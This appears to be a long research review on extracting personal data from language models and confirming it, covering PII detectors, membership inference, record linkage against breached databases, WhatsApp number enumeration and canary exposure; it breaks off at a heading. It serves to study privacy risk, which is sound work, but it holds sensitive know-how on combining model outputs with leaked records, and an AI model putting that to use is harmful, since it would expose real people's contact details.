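To train and test the detector, the researchers invented 5,000 people, each with 16 kinds of personal detail, including addresses, bank accounts and diagnoses. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 15,000 items from this data for 30 passes (epochs). They queried the models, marked each answer right or wrong, and trained the detector on equal numbers of both. Its accuracy averaged 92.69 per cent and ranged from 90.86 to 95.47 per cent across the models. An older detector that looks at a single layer reached 87.79 per cent on the same task,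 so most of the benefit comes from having any access to the model's internals.

Repetition doesn't seem to explain the result. Thirty passes is far more than most text gets in a model's first stage of training, but accuracy on Llama-3-8B was still 88 per cent with 5 passes, and even after 30 the model could recall only about half of the details.

Unfamiliar data is a bigger problem for the detector. When He and colleagues left phone numbers, bank accounts and appointment dates out of its training, its accuracy on them averaged 79.5 per cent. For jobs, diagnoses and prescriptions it was 68.4 per cent. Rewording the questions reduced accuracy on one model, Mistral-7B, to 63.5 per cent. That model gave about 100 correct answers to 15,000 reworded questions, and these looked much like its wrong answers.

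The most realistic test used 100 real, publicly available details and two models that the researchers had not fine-tuned. Accuracy averaged about 69 per cent on both. This figure is hard to interpret, because a detector that rejected every answer would score 69 per cent if 69 of the 100 answers were wrong.

The full detector needs the model's weights, so it can't be used on closed commercial models. A reduced version that uses only output probabilities was 84 to 87 per cent accurate, but the researchers had fine-tuned the target models and the model used to train the detector on similar data.

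### What accuracy means when few details are real

A detector tested on equal numbers of right and wrong answers will look much less precise when most answers are wrong. If a share π of the details are real, and the test accepts a share t of the real ones and a share a of the false ones, its precision is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)a).

Suppose a model outputs 10,000 details and 2 per cent are real, slightly more than the share Makhlouf and colleagues verified when they prompted GPT-Neo-1.3B with ordinary sentences. A detector that rejected every detail would be 98 per cent accurate but would find none of the real ones. If PrivacyXray were 92.69 per cent accurate on both real and false details, it would accept 185 of the 200 real ones and 716 of the 9,800 false ones. Its precision, the share of accepted details that are real, would be about 21 per cent, compared with 2 per cent if every detail were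 accepted. At 69 per cent accuracy, it would accept 138 real details and 3,038 false ones, and its precision would be about 4 per cent.

An attacker can set a stricter threshold to improve precision. If only 2 per cent of the details in the output are real, the test must accept real details at 49 times the rate of false ones for half of the accepted details to be real. The ratio is about 13 for PrivacyXray at the accuracy above, and about 8 for the confirmation step that Al Sahili and colleagues tested, at the threshold given earlier. Zhu and Yang's best result has a ratio of about 72, but it is for testing whether the model has learned about a person, not whether a detail is right.

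These tests would therefore rarely be precise enough for a targeted attack. They are much more useful when a model is reproducing training text. If half of the details were real, PrivacyXray's precision would be about 93 per cent.

### Showing that a detail came from training data

Regulators and claimants may also need to establish provenance. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a statistical test. The claimant starts by supposing that the developer trained the model f on a dataset D₀ that did not contain the text x, then looks for a result that would be very unlikely in that case. The false-positive rate is

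FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], with f drawn from Train(D₀),

where T is the test score and S is the range of scores that counts as evidence. The probability is over repeated training runs without x, which outsiders lack the data and money to carry out.

Researchers usually keep the one existing model and run the test on other texts instead. Zhang and colleagues argue that this cannot replace the missing training runs. Texts written after the model's training data was collected cover different events, so the model may assign them lower probability for that reason alone. Unpublished drafts of the same text are a closer match, but publishing a text changes what other people write.

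To illustrate the effect of publication, they imagine that J. K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list. A model trained without the books would still assign the published text a higher probability than a version with another name, because so many web pages mention Harry Potter. Similarly, a model might assign Petra's phone number a higher probability than other numbers because it appears in a directory, even if the developer had removed the disputed page.

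Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof: the reproduction of long passages, watermarks (hidden statistical patterns in a text), and canaries (random strings that the text's owner plants in it before publication). If the owner picks a canary at random from N possible strings and the model ranks it among the k most probable, the false-positive rate is at most k/N.

The chance that a model produces a given text by luck is at most roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible outputs. That chance is tiny for a long passage, which has a vast number of plausible alternatives. But a phone number whose first six digits the model can guess has only 10,000 possible endings, so after 100 prompts the limit is already 1 per cent. Someone who tests thousands of people's numbers this way should expect some false matches.

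The objection matters much less to an attacker, who doesn't have to convince a court. Zhang and colleagues themselves consider membership inference useful for narrowing down outputs before a check that takes more work, and this use doesn't require knowing the exact false-positive rate.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50-billion-token stage in the pretraining of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, but replaced a small share of the text with other documents. They had matched these documents in pairs by source, length and difficulty, and they tossed a coin to choose which one of each pair to insert. The institute's original run used the same data in the same order apart from the replacements, so the researchers could compare how the model behaved with and without the inserted documents, which outsiders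 cannot do.

In 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model and inserted at most once, the inserted document gained more probability than its partner 85 per cent of the time. But a test that compared the two runs, with a false positive rate of 1 per cent, found only 3.8 per cent of the inserted documents because scores vary widely between documents. Adjusting for that variation raised the figure to 8.8 per cent. Tests that used only one model did little better than chance, with an AUC of at most 0.57. If only 1 document in 500 had been in the training data, 0.8 per cent of the documents flagged by the first test would have been in it.

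Some documents were easier to detect. With a threshold set for each source, the test found 52 per cent of short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. It found about 79 per cent of scientific papers inserted eight times, although that figure comes from only about 100 pairs. Repetition therefore makes a text easier to detect as well as to extract.

The experiment also supports the Harry Potter argument. The model assigned higher probability even to papers from the preprint server arXiv that Banaei and colleagues had not inserted, because it had trained on other arXiv papers. This gain was nearly twice as large as the effect of inserting a paper. Someone who compared such papers with StackExchange posts would wrongly conclude that the model had trained on those papers.

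These results look much worse than those of Al Sahili and colleagues, who had a different task. They separated correct continuations from the model's own mistakes, while Banaei and colleagues had to separate real documents from other real documents. Probability seems to be a better guide to whether an output is correct than to whether a given document was in the training data. According to Al Sahili and colleagues, a 2025 study by Hayes and others found that the texts most vulnerable to membership inference are not necessarily the easiest to extract.

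Satvaty and colleagues applied membership inference to single personal details. They further trained Pythia models on sentences containing such details, then replaced one detail in each sentence with another of the same type and tested whether the model's predictions favoured the original. After one pass over the data, existing methods had an AUC of only 0.51 to 0.54. The best new method compares the original with look-alike values and scores the words that follow the detail, since a memorized detail should make them easier to predict. Its AUC was 0.64, and it identified 12 per cent of the originals at a 5 per cent false-positive rate. Further passes made the originals easier to detect.

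That best result came from a test with substitute details that were new to the model. When the model had seen the substitutes in other sentences, the highest AUC fell to 0.61. This harder test is closer to checking association.

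## Checking an output against breached and public records

An attacker with outside records can check whether a detail produced by a model matches one of them. The strength of a match as evidence depends on how often real details appear in the records and how often invented ones do. Researchers faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when they began using computers to link birth, death and other vital records to trace hereditary diseases.

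### The Fellegi–Sunter model

Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out what became the standard method in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). Their model considers every pair that combines one record from each of two files. A pair is a match if both records describe the same person. The files share no identifier that would settle the question, so the linker compares the fields they have in common, such as surname and date of birth. Two probabilities describe each field:

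- m is the probability that the field agrees when the records are a match
- u is the probability that it agrees when they are not

Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the UK Ministry of Justice's record-linkage software, treats m, the probability that a field agrees when two records belong to the same person, as a measure of data quality. It treats u, the probability that the field agrees when the records belong to different people, as a measure of coincidence. Dates of birth might agree in 98 per cent of true matches and differ in the rest because of data errors. If births were spread evenly over about 30 years, only about one in 10,000 pairs of different people would share a date of birth, while about half would be of the same sex. Agreement on date of birth is therefore much stronger evidence of a match than agreement on sex.

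The strength of the evidence is the field's weight, log₂(m/u). Each extra unit of weight doubles the odds of a match. If the field disagrees, the weight is log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), as Resnick (2017) sets out, and it is normally negative. The linker starts from λ, the probability that a pair is a match before any comparison, and multiplies:

odds after comparison = λ/(1 − λ) × m₁/u₁ × m₂/u₂ × …

A field that disagrees contributes (1 − m)/(1 − u) instead. Odds of o correspond to a probability of o/(1 + o).

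In an example from the Splink guide, the prior odds have a weight of −6.67. Agreement on forename, surname and email address adds 19.23, while disagreement on date of birth and city subtracts 3.09. The total is about 9.5, which corresponds to a 99.9 per cent probability that the two records describe the same person, even though two of the five fields disagree.

The linker then sorts the pairs by total weight. *Using the EM Algorithm for Weight Computation in the Fellegi-Sunter Model* (Winkler, 2000) describes linkage rules as ways of dividing the pairs into links, which the linker treats as matches, and other groups. Pairs above an upper cutoff become links, those below a lower cutoff do not, and a person usually examines the rest. Resnick reports that Fellegi and Sunter showed that these weights minimize one kind of error for a given level of the other. An attacker would set the cutoffs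 according to how serious a mistake would be.

The model needs adapting before it can test a language model's output. The question becomes whether a detail is real, m becomes the share of real details that the records contain, and u becomes the share of invented details that they contain by chance. The number of records now matters. Two people's dates of birth agree by chance in about 1 pair in 10,000, but searching a leak of a million people for a date alone will find about 100 people. A matching date is evidence only if the attacker finds the named person first and then compares the dates.

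Four-digit PINs are an extreme case, in which u reaches 1. Hunt notes that the breached passwords collected by Have I Been Pwned already include every possible four-digit number, so finding a model's four-digit PIN among them provides no evidence.

### A worked example

Makhlouf and colleagues verified 27 of the 1,632 email addresses that GPT-Neo-1.3B produced per run, or 1.7 per cent. The odds that an address is real are therefore 27 to 1,605, or 0.0168. The values of m and u below are illustrative.

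Suppose an attacker's records contain 60 per cent of real addresses (m = 0.6) and 1 per cent of invented ones (u = 0.01). A match multiplies the odds that an address is real by 0.6/0.01 = 60, to about 1.01, which is a probability of about 50 per cent. Counting gives the same answer, because the records would contain about 16 of the 27 real addresses and about 16 of the 1,605 invented ones.

| What must agree | m | u | Real addresses confirmed | Invented addresses confirmed | Chance that a confirmed address is real |
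|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address | 0.6 | 0.01 | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| Name and address together | 0.6 | 0.0001 | 16 | 0.2 | 99% |
| Address that is easy to guess | 0.6 | 0.1 | 16 | 160 | 9% |

The attacker confirms the same 16 real addresses in every row, and only the number of chance matches changes. When 50 per cent of confirmed addresses are correct, using one is worthwhile if the attacker gains more from a correct address than they lose from a wrong one. At 99 per cent, it is worthwhile even if they lose almost 100 times as much from a wrong address as they gain from a correct one, which makes impersonation feasible.

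A failed match changes the probability much less than a successful one. With m = 0.6 and u = 0.01, it multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.99, or about 0.4, so the probability falls from 1.7 to about 0.7 per cent. About 11 of the 27 real addresses stay unconfirmed among nearly 1,600 hallucinated ones, which still protect the owners of those 11, at least from this attacker.

The 99 per cent figure depends on two assumptions. One is that the fields are independent, which the Splink guide calls a key assumption of the model. If they are, also requiring a name with the same chance of agreeing lowers u from 0.01 to 0.01 × 0.01. But an email address built from a name is not independent of it. If a model invents Petra Quillfeather and petra.quillfeather@example.com, and a record happens to contain that address, the record very probably contains that name too. Requiring the name would then exclude hardly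 any chance matches, and the probability would stay near 50 per cent. A name adds much more to a phone number, because the owner's name can't be inferred from the digits.

The other assumption is that the records have the right name beside every real address they contain. If they had the right name only 60 per cent of the time, m would fall to 0.36. The probability after a match would still be about 98 per cent, but the attacker would confirm only about 10 of the 27. The example also assumes that the model put the right names beside its real addresses, which Makhlouf and colleagues did not check.

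The share of outputs that are real before checking matters as much as the check itself. When GPT-J-6B was prompted with a blank email header, 7.5 per cent of the addresses it produced were real. Among those that passed the same match on the address alone, the share would be 83 per cent. An attacker with access to a model's internals could also combine the records with a detector such as PrivacyXray, which at its best accepted real details at about 13 times the rate of false ones. If the two checks made their mistakes independently, the original 1.7 per cent would rise to about 93 per cent among outputs that passed both. The mistakes may well be related, because an address that follows a common pattern is both easy for a model to predict and likely to belong to somebody.

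None of the extraction studies described earlier measured u for email addresses, so we don't know which row of the table is most realistic. u probably differs between kinds of address. Have I Been Pwned warns that most usernames, even ones that look unique, have probably had more than one owner, because there are several billion internet users. The same reasoning suggests that an invented address made of a common name and a large free email provider will often exist.

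### How many people the records cover

There is better evidence about m. Have I Been Pwned's home page, *Check if your email address is in a data breach*, listed 17.3 billion accounts from 935 breached sites, about twice the number of people alive. The service loaded its 1,000th breach in 2026. Hunt (2026), in *1000 Data Breaches Later the Disclosure Lag Is Worse Than Ever*, reports that the service already held many of the addresses in two new breaches from older ones: 85 per cent of the 7.5 million from Carnival, a cruise operator, and 60 per cent of the 197,000 from Zara, a clothing retailer.

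A single large collection can cover many people. Hunt reports that in 2025 the service loaded a list of nearly 2 billion addresses, its largest until then, and found that 2.9 million of its own 5.9 million subscribers (49 per cent) were on it.

An m of 0.6 is therefore plausible for addresses in current use, but these groups are not random samples. Carnival's and Zara's customers had all given an address to at least one company that criminals later targeted, and some people may subscribe to a breach alert because of an earlier breach. An office address that stopped working in 2001, like many of Enron's, had much less time to end up in a customer database. If m were 0.1 for such addresses, a match would raise the probability in the worked example to about 14 per cent instead of 50.

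The supply of breached records is still growing. In June 2026, Have I Been Pwned added 56 million addresses from stealer logs, which are records that malicious software copies from infected computers (*June 2026 Stealer Logs Data Breach*, 2026). *Two Database Leaks Expose More Than 3.5 Billion Records* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that two unsecured databases exposed login and identity records that November. More records raise m, so fewer real details go unconfirmed. They also raise u, because an invented detail has more entries it could match by chance.

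Headline figures greatly exaggerate this growth because they count rows, and one person can appear in many rows. In June 2025, news outlets reported a breach of 16 billion passwords. Hunt examined 2.7 billion rows of the data in *That 16 Billion Password Story (AKA "Data Troll")* and found 109 million different email addresses. Have I Been Pwned already had 96 per cent of them, so the data added 4.4 million new addresses.

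Public records have leaked in bulk too. National Public Data was an American company that sold background checks and criminal records to investigators and other businesses. In 2024 criminals offered what they described as 2.9 billion of its records for sale. Hunt (2024), in *Inside the 3 Billion People National Public Data Breach*, took samples of 100 million rows and found that only 31 per cent had unique social security numbers, which would reduce the 2.9 billion to about 900 million. One set of six rows all described the same person, with the names in different orders and different addresses in the same city.

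Old addresses and name variants can help confirm a detail. A model may have learned an address that the person left years ago, and a record with only the current address would not confirm it. But having six versions of a person's details also makes it more likely that a false detail will match one of them.

Some people can't be found in these sources. vx-underground, a group of malware researchers, searched the National Public Data files and found nobody who had used a service that removes people's details from such databases. Have I Been Pwned also lets people remove their addresses from its public search, and it allows only the verified owner of an address to search for it in 87 sensitive breaches, such as those of dating sites. These restrictions don't stop a criminal who has the stolen files from searching them directly.

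If a person had no chance of appearing in the attacker's records, m is zero, and a failed match barely changes the odds. Invented details therefore protect people with few records much better than they protect people whose details have leaked many times.

### Errors in the records

A record can also be wrong. Hunt searched a second, larger set of files that criminals attributed to National Public Data and found one of his email addresses in 28 rows. The names, street addresses and two dates of birth listed with it were not his. Anyone who looked up the email address would have confirmed that it exists but linked it to the wrong person. If a model had correctly given Hunt's name and email address, it would have failed a check that required both to match the record.

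Other entries are out of date. When Hunt asked people about passwords listed beside their addresses in the 2-billion-address collection, several recognized ones they had last used ten or more years earlier. According to vx-underground, the first set of National Public Data files included people who had been dead for nearly two decades. A match with an old record may still be good evidence that a model learned a real detail, since training data is often old too, but it doesn't reliably show how to reach someone today.

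Some collections contain data whose origin nobody has established. Have I Been Pwned labels a breach "fabricated" if it is made up, and "unverified" if some of the data is genuine but the service can't establish that the breach is. It also includes spam lists, whose compilers often get people's details by promising a reward. Hunt loaded 134 million email addresses from the second set of National Public Data files as unverified, because the files were a jumble that included data from other breaches and a directory of British businesses.

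Fabricated breach entries could be especially misleading when used to check a language model's output. Someone who pads a fake breach with made-up email addresses is likely to join first names and surnames to popular domains, as a model does. If both follow the same pattern, they will sometimes produce the same made-up address.

A genuine entry may also prove less than it appears to. In December 2026 Have I Been Pwned added 711,462 email addresses from BreachForums, a hacking forum. Touil (2026), in *BreachForums Breach Adds 711,462 Emails to Have I Been Pwned*, points out that these include addresses that people had only quoted in posts. Finding an address there does not show that its owner had an account. If a model described someone as a member of BreachForums, the match would seem to support a damaging claim that may be false.

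### When the model and the record have the same source

If two independent sources agree on a detail, they are unlikely to have made the same mistake. That reasoning fails if one source copied the other, or if both copied a third.

Breach collections contain many records copied from one another. The list of 2 billion addresses, for example, consists of email addresses and passwords from previous breaches, according to Have I Been Pwned's *Synthient Credential Stuffing Threat Data Breach*. Suppose an attacker finds an address in two collections, each with m = 0.6 and u = 0.01. If the collections were independent, the two matches would multiply the odds by 60 × 60 = 3,600, and the probability would rise from 1.7 per cent to about 98 per cent. If the second collection is a copy of the first, the probability stays at 50 per cent, and an attacker who treats the two matches as independent will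 be far too confident.

A record can also match a wrong output because the same error was copied into both the record and the model's training data. For example, a web page might give the wrong phone number for Petra Quillfeather. If a developer includes the page in a model's training data and a data broker copies it into its files, the model may produce the wrong number and the broker's record will appear to confirm it. The usual estimate of chance matches doesn't account for this, because the match comes from a shared source.

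If a share s of a model's false details come from errors that the records also contain, and the rest match by chance at the rate u₀, the overall rate is

u = s + (1 − s)u₀.

With u₀ = 0.01 and s = 0.05, u is about 0.06, and a match raises the probability in the worked example to 14 or 15 per cent instead of 50. The 5 per cent is only an illustration, but it shows that a small rate of shared error can produce more false matches than coincidence does. Shared error affects a joint check of name and number most, because the page supplied both, so requiring the name no longer removes the false match.

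The same match can be good evidence of provenance even if the number is wrong and wouldn't reach Petra. If a model and a data broker give the same wrong number for the same person, both probably got it from an existing source, because an unusual error is harder to explain by guesswork than a correct detail that follows a pattern.

When Have I Been Pwned decides whether a breach is genuine, it searches the web for the data, among other checks, because data that appears elsewhere may be a copy. Extraction researchers often run the same search but treat a match as proof that the model memorized the detail.

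Sivashanmugam (2025), in *Model Inversion Attacks on Llama 3*, took that approach with Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta. Three short prompts produced a bank's name and post office box, a person's email address with a phone number and a LinkedIn link, and what looked like the start of a password. Sivashanmugam searched the web and found that the bank exists and has that post office box, and that the link leads to a real person's profile. Sivashanmugam presents these results as proof that the model had memorized the details from its training data.

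The search confirmed only that the bank's postal address exists and belongs to the bank. Memorization is a reasonable explanation, since a model would rarely guess the right box number, but anyone can look up a bank's postal address. For the person, the search confirmed only that the LinkedIn profile exists. LinkedIn addresses often consist of a name, so a model could produce a working one by following the pattern. The paper doesn't report checking whether the email address or phone number belonged to the profile's owner, though those details would matter most to that person.

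The paper also gives no specific memorization rates, which Sivashanmugam acknowledges, along with the need for tests with more varied prompts. Without knowing how many outputs fail such a search, or how often an invented profile link leads to a real person, a reader can't estimate m or u, and a few successes could be coincidence. Carlini and colleagues also relied on web searches, but GPT-2's developers then checked the results against the training data.

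### Confirming that a phone number exists

An attacker can sometimes check a phone number without leaked records. Messaging apps show users which of their contacts have accounts, so anyone who adds a number to their contacts can find out whether it is in use. For *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025), Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues generated 63 billion mobile numbers with valid formats for 245 countries. They checked all of them on WhatsApp between December 2024 and April 2025 and found 3.5 billion accounts. They used one university server to check more than 100 million numbers an hour and met no effective limit.

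The study did not involve language models, but its results provide a measured rate of chance matches, which the email studies lack. Dividing the number of accounts by the number of valid-format phone numbers gives the probability that a random valid-format number belongs to a WhatsApp user.

| Country | Valid-format numbers | WhatsApp accounts | Chance that a random number has an account |
|---|---|---|---|
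| India | 3.33 billion | 749 million | 22% |
| Russia | 1.00 billion | 133 million | 13% |
| Germany | 1.33 billion | 75 million | 5.6% |
| United States | 2.87 billion | 138 million | 4.8% |

A model that generated American phone numbers at random would produce a WhatsApp user's number about once in 21 attempts, and one that generated Indian numbers would do so more than once in five.

A model that has learned which prefixes are in use will produce real phone numbers more often, and earlier studies cited by Gegenhuber and colleagues suggest how much more. A 2021 study that tried only ranges belonging to American mobile operators found that about 10 per cent of the numbers had WhatsApp accounts. Another study tried 101,000 numbers on KakaoTalk, a Korean messaging app, and half had accounts.

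The researchers also measured how often genuine numbers pass the check. In 2021 somebody published details of about 500 million Facebook users that scrapers had collected in 2019. Of the 488 million valid phone numbers in that leak, 58 per cent still had WhatsApp accounts. Among the American numbers, about 19 million of 32 million did, or 60 per cent.

With m = 0.60 and u = 0.048, a match on an American number multiplies the odds that it is real by about 12. If 2 per cent of the numbers in a model's output were real, a match would raise that probability to about 20 per cent. Four out of five matched numbers would be ones the model had invented that happened to belong to somebody. The true probability may be lower than 20 per cent, because Facebook users are probably more likely than other people to use WhatsApp, which has the same owner.

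An active number may also now belong to someone else. In the United States, around 4 per cent of WhatsApp accounts disappeared each month. If every account were equally likely to disappear and none came back, only about 1 in 20 would remain after six years, yet 60 per cent of the leaked American numbers were active. So either most of the accounts that disappeared were short-lived, or some numbers returned to WhatsApp, possibly with new owners. The study did not check whether the numbers still belonged to the people named in the leak.

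About 57 per cent of the accounts had a public profile picture, and a face-detection program found faces in two-thirds of a sample of 500,000 pictures from accounts with the +1 dialling code. Some users' descriptions of themselves included an email address or a link to another profile. An attacker who knows what someone looks like, or has another of their details, could use this to check whether the number is theirs.

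Gegenhuber and colleagues argue that longer phone numbers would make it harder to find accounts by trying every possibility only if operators assigned numbers at random across the whole range. Austria, with 9 million people, has more than 500 billion valid mobile numbers, but the researchers still covered it by working out which ranges are in use, which reduced the total to 480 million. Longer, randomly assigned numbers would make it easier to check a model's output, because invented numbers would almost never match a real account, so a single match would be strong evidence that the model hadn't invented the number.

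WhatsApp has since blocked the method the researchers used. They first reported the lack of limits to Meta in September 2024 and told it in April 2025 that they had tested numbers on a large scale. Meta closed that report as "not applicable". It began working with the researchers only after they had set a publication date, and by early October 2025 they had confirmed that new limits worked. WhatsApp now restricts how many different accounts a user can look up over the lifetime of their own account, and how many public pictures and descriptions they can see. The researchers deleted their data before publishing.

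The limits should prevent anyone from checking millions of phone numbers extracted from a model, but they can't prevent every check, because the app still has to show ordinary users whether a new contact has an account. Someone checking a handful of a model's candidate numbers for one person would look much like any other user.

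## Starting from leaked records and asking the model to complete them

An attacker can also start with a leaked record and use a model to fill in what is missing. Suppose a leaked customer list gives Petra Quillfeather's name, employer and town but no phone number. The attacker could ask the model for her number. If another leak lists phone numbers from her town without their owners' names, the attacker could instead have the model score each number and pick the most probable one.

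Hallucination protects a person much less when the model only has to choose from a list of numbers. The model can't add an invented number, so its only possible mistake is to rank someone else's number first, which it always does if the person's own number isn't on the list.

### Measuring how far a model narrows the choice

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a measure of this narrowing called exposure. It takes every candidate in a set R, sorts them by the probability the model gives each, and finds the rank of the true value:

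exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank).

If the list contains 1,024 phone numbers, log₂|R| is 10. Someone guessing at random would need about 512 guesses on average to reach Petra's number, while someone guessing in the model's order would need as many guesses as the number's rank.

| Rank of the true number | Exposure | Chance of ranking this high by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 in 128 |
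| 32 | 5 | 1 in 32 |
| 512 | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 1,024 | 0 | certain |

Each extra unit of exposure halves the number of guesses. The maximum depends on the number of candidates, so an exposure of 10 is a perfect score here but a modest one among a billion. Jagielski (2023) calculates in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* that a model that has memorized nothing would have a median exposure of 1 and a mean of about 1.44, so an average of 1.4 across many people is no evidence of leakage.

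Carlini and colleagues added a single sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the result. When they gave the model the first two to four digits, it completed the other five to seven.

They repeated the experiment with a random nine-digit number. The model ranked it first among all billion possibilities and gave it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up. But the model's most probable first digit was wrong, so letting it write the number would have failed. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) measures recovery separately from exposure because a secret can rank first without the model producing it under greedy decoding. Tests that only read a model's output can therefore miss details that an attacker with a list of candidates could find.

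The researchers also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, by inserting random phrases into its training data. Phrases that made up about one in a billion training sequences left no measurable trace. Even a phrase inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10, far too low for their extraction methods to find it. But memorization this weak can still be enough to pick out the true phrase from a short list, because a random alternative outranks it only about one time in 1,000. On a list of 100 candidates, the true phrase would come first about nine times in ten.

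These tests use random secrets, which a model can't guess. But an email address that follows a naming pattern, like Petra's, could reach an exposure of 10 among 1,024 addresses even if it wasn't in the training data.

### Extraction, reconstruction and inference

*Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three tasks by what the attacker knows. In extraction, the attacker knows nothing about the training text and collects whatever personal details the model produces. In reconstruction, the attacker has a passage from the training text with a personal detail blanked out and tries to restore it. In inference, the attacker also has a list of candidates that includes the right one.

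They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, Enron emails, and Yelp reviews of health care providers. To fill a blank, they inserted each candidate into the passage and chose the one that made the whole passage most probable. For reconstruction, the model had to generate the candidates itself. The table shows the share of correct answers from GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters.

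| Fine-tuning data | Reconstruction (people's names) | Inference, 100 candidates | Inference, 500 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court cases | 18.3% | 70.1% | 51.0% |
| Enron emails | 12.7% | 50.5% | 34.1% |
| Health care reviews | 1.7% | 28.3% | 15.6% |

A random guess would be right 1 per cent of the time with 100 candidates and 0.2 per cent with 500. A longer list lowers the model's accuracy, but by much less than it lowers the odds of a lucky guess.

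A leaked database could help by supplying candidate answers, because the model is better at recognizing the right answer than at generating it. When reconstructing names in the Enron emails, the model chose the right name about 70 per cent of the time if that name was among its own candidates, but it often failed to generate the right name.

The attacker in this test has the exact training passage around the blank and knows that the right answer is on the list, advantages that a real attacker would often lack. But the wrong candidates also came from the training data, so the model had to connect the right name with the passage, and just picking a name that appeared in training wasn't enough.

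Lukas and colleagues also tried to exclude answers that could be inferred from the passage. Their example is an email that blanks out the recipient's name but mentions a homepage whose address contains it. They discarded every case that GPT-2 got right before fine-tuning. This removes guesses that any model could make, but it may not remove guesses based on a pattern learned during fine-tuning, such as one company's rule for forming addresses.

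### More knowledge and more queries

*PII-Scope* tested how much different kinds of knowledge help an attacker who has no list of candidates, using GPT-J-6B before any fine-tuning. The researchers tried to recover the email addresses of 308 people in the Enron emails and, separately, the phone numbers of 436. In some tests the attacker also knew details of up to 64 other people. The single-query figures are for the best setting, and the repeated-query figures count a person if at least one of 256 to 768 answers was right.

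| What the attacker knows | Email, one query | Email, repeated queries | Phone, one query | Phone, repeated queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's name | 2.6% | 14.0% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| The name, and other people's names and details | 8.1% | 23.4% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| The name, and training text about other people | 8.8% | 28.9% | 1.6% | 8.2% |
| The training text just before the person's own detail | 15.6% | 39.0% | 4.1% | 11.7% |

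The paper reports this test's result as 39.0 per cent here and 33.6 per cent elsewhere. Knowing the right training text helps most, but few attackers would have it. Someone with a breach corpus is much more likely to know other people's names and addresses, and knowing these tripled the single-query success rate for emails.

With only a name and 256 queries per person, the researchers recovered about 43 of the 308 addresses, but these were among nearly 79,000 answers, many of them presumably repeats. Without a way to check the answers, an attacker couldn't tell most of the 43 correct addresses from hallucinated ones.

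One experiment assumed that the attacker could check whether an extracted address was correct. After each round, the researchers added the addresses they had recovered to the attacker's knowledge and tried again. The average success rate rose from 4–7 per cent after one round to 8–11 per cent after ten, depending on the wording of the query. *PII-Scope* suggests that a real attacker might confirm an address by writing to it. An attacker could also confirm some addresses from breached records, without contacting anyone.

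Querying several related models can also extract more personal details than querying one. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2025) gave Pythia models the training text that came before 2,000 personal details. The best single model produced 22.2 per cent of the details. Combining answers from models of different sizes raised the share to 31.0 per cent, and combining answers from versions saved at different points in training raised it to 33.1 per cent. As in the repeated-query tests, a detail counts as extracted if any one answer is correct.

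### How much the prompt gives away

In *PII-Scope*, a model given only a name was 28 times as likely to produce the right email address as the right phone number after repeated queries. The paper suggests this is partly because email addresses, unlike phone numbers, often contain the owner's name. The model may therefore have guessed some of the addresses rather than memorized them.

Luo and colleagues make the strongest form of this objection, arguing that studies of this kind have mistaken pattern completion for memorization and so have greatly overstated how much personal information models memorize. They tested three multilingual models, with 560 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters, on contact details from the models' public training data in 32 languages. They gave each model the 100 tokens that preceded a detail in the training data and generated one continuation with greedy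 decoding.

The largest model correctly completed 1.08 per cent of the email addresses (527) and 0.23 per cent of the phone numbers (118). For each address and number, the researchers measured overlap, the fraction of the detail that the prompt already reveals. For email addresses, they scored the parts before and after the @ sign separately and took an average weighted by length. Overlap averaged 0.90 for the addresses the model got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18.

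When they counted only email addresses with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate fell almost to zero. Many of the recovered phone numbers followed a fax number or another extension that differed by a digit or two. Half of them were French, because the French data contained many near-identical numbers.

These overlap figures alone don't prove that the model was guessing, since it could have memorized an address that was also easy to guess. Better evidence comes from 16,826 further examples whose email addresses were not in the training data. At every level of overlap, the model completed these unseen addresses about as often as the ones it had trained on. If memory had contributed much, the model should have completed the addresses from its training data more often.

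Prompts that gave the model a person's name, sometimes with another personal detail, worked even less well, recovering 0.06 per cent of the email addresses. More than 80 per cent of the recovered addresses were Gmail addresses that closely matched the name. The few correct phone numbers came from prompts in which the person's email address already contained the digits.

A few results do look like memorization. The largest model completed a Belarusian email address that had no overlap with its prompt, an English phone number with an overlap of 0.20 and a Swedish one with 0.33. Such cases are very rare in these tests, but the low average doesn't help the people whose details the model completed.

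The researchers also asked the models for lists of contact details without naming anyone. Of the email addresses the largest model produced, 140 (0.29 per cent) were real, as were 2,074 (0.28 per cent) of the phone numbers. Some of the output was generic, such as addresses beginning "info@". The other tests had recovered none of these real details. Luo and colleagues call this leakage negligible.

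That description is fair for an attacker who can't tell the real details from the rest, but less convincing for one with outside records. At the match rates in the earlier worked example, a match would raise the chance that an email address is real from 0.29 per cent to about 15 per cent. The prompt can't have revealed these details either, although some of the phone numbers may be real by coincidence.

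Eight membership inference tests on passages containing email addresses did little better than chance, with an average AUC between 0.50 and 0.60. On the largest model, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, they identified 1.3 to 1.7 per cent of the passages that had been in the training data. Tests of whole documents, described earlier, were similarly weak.

### Why a correct guess still exposes someone

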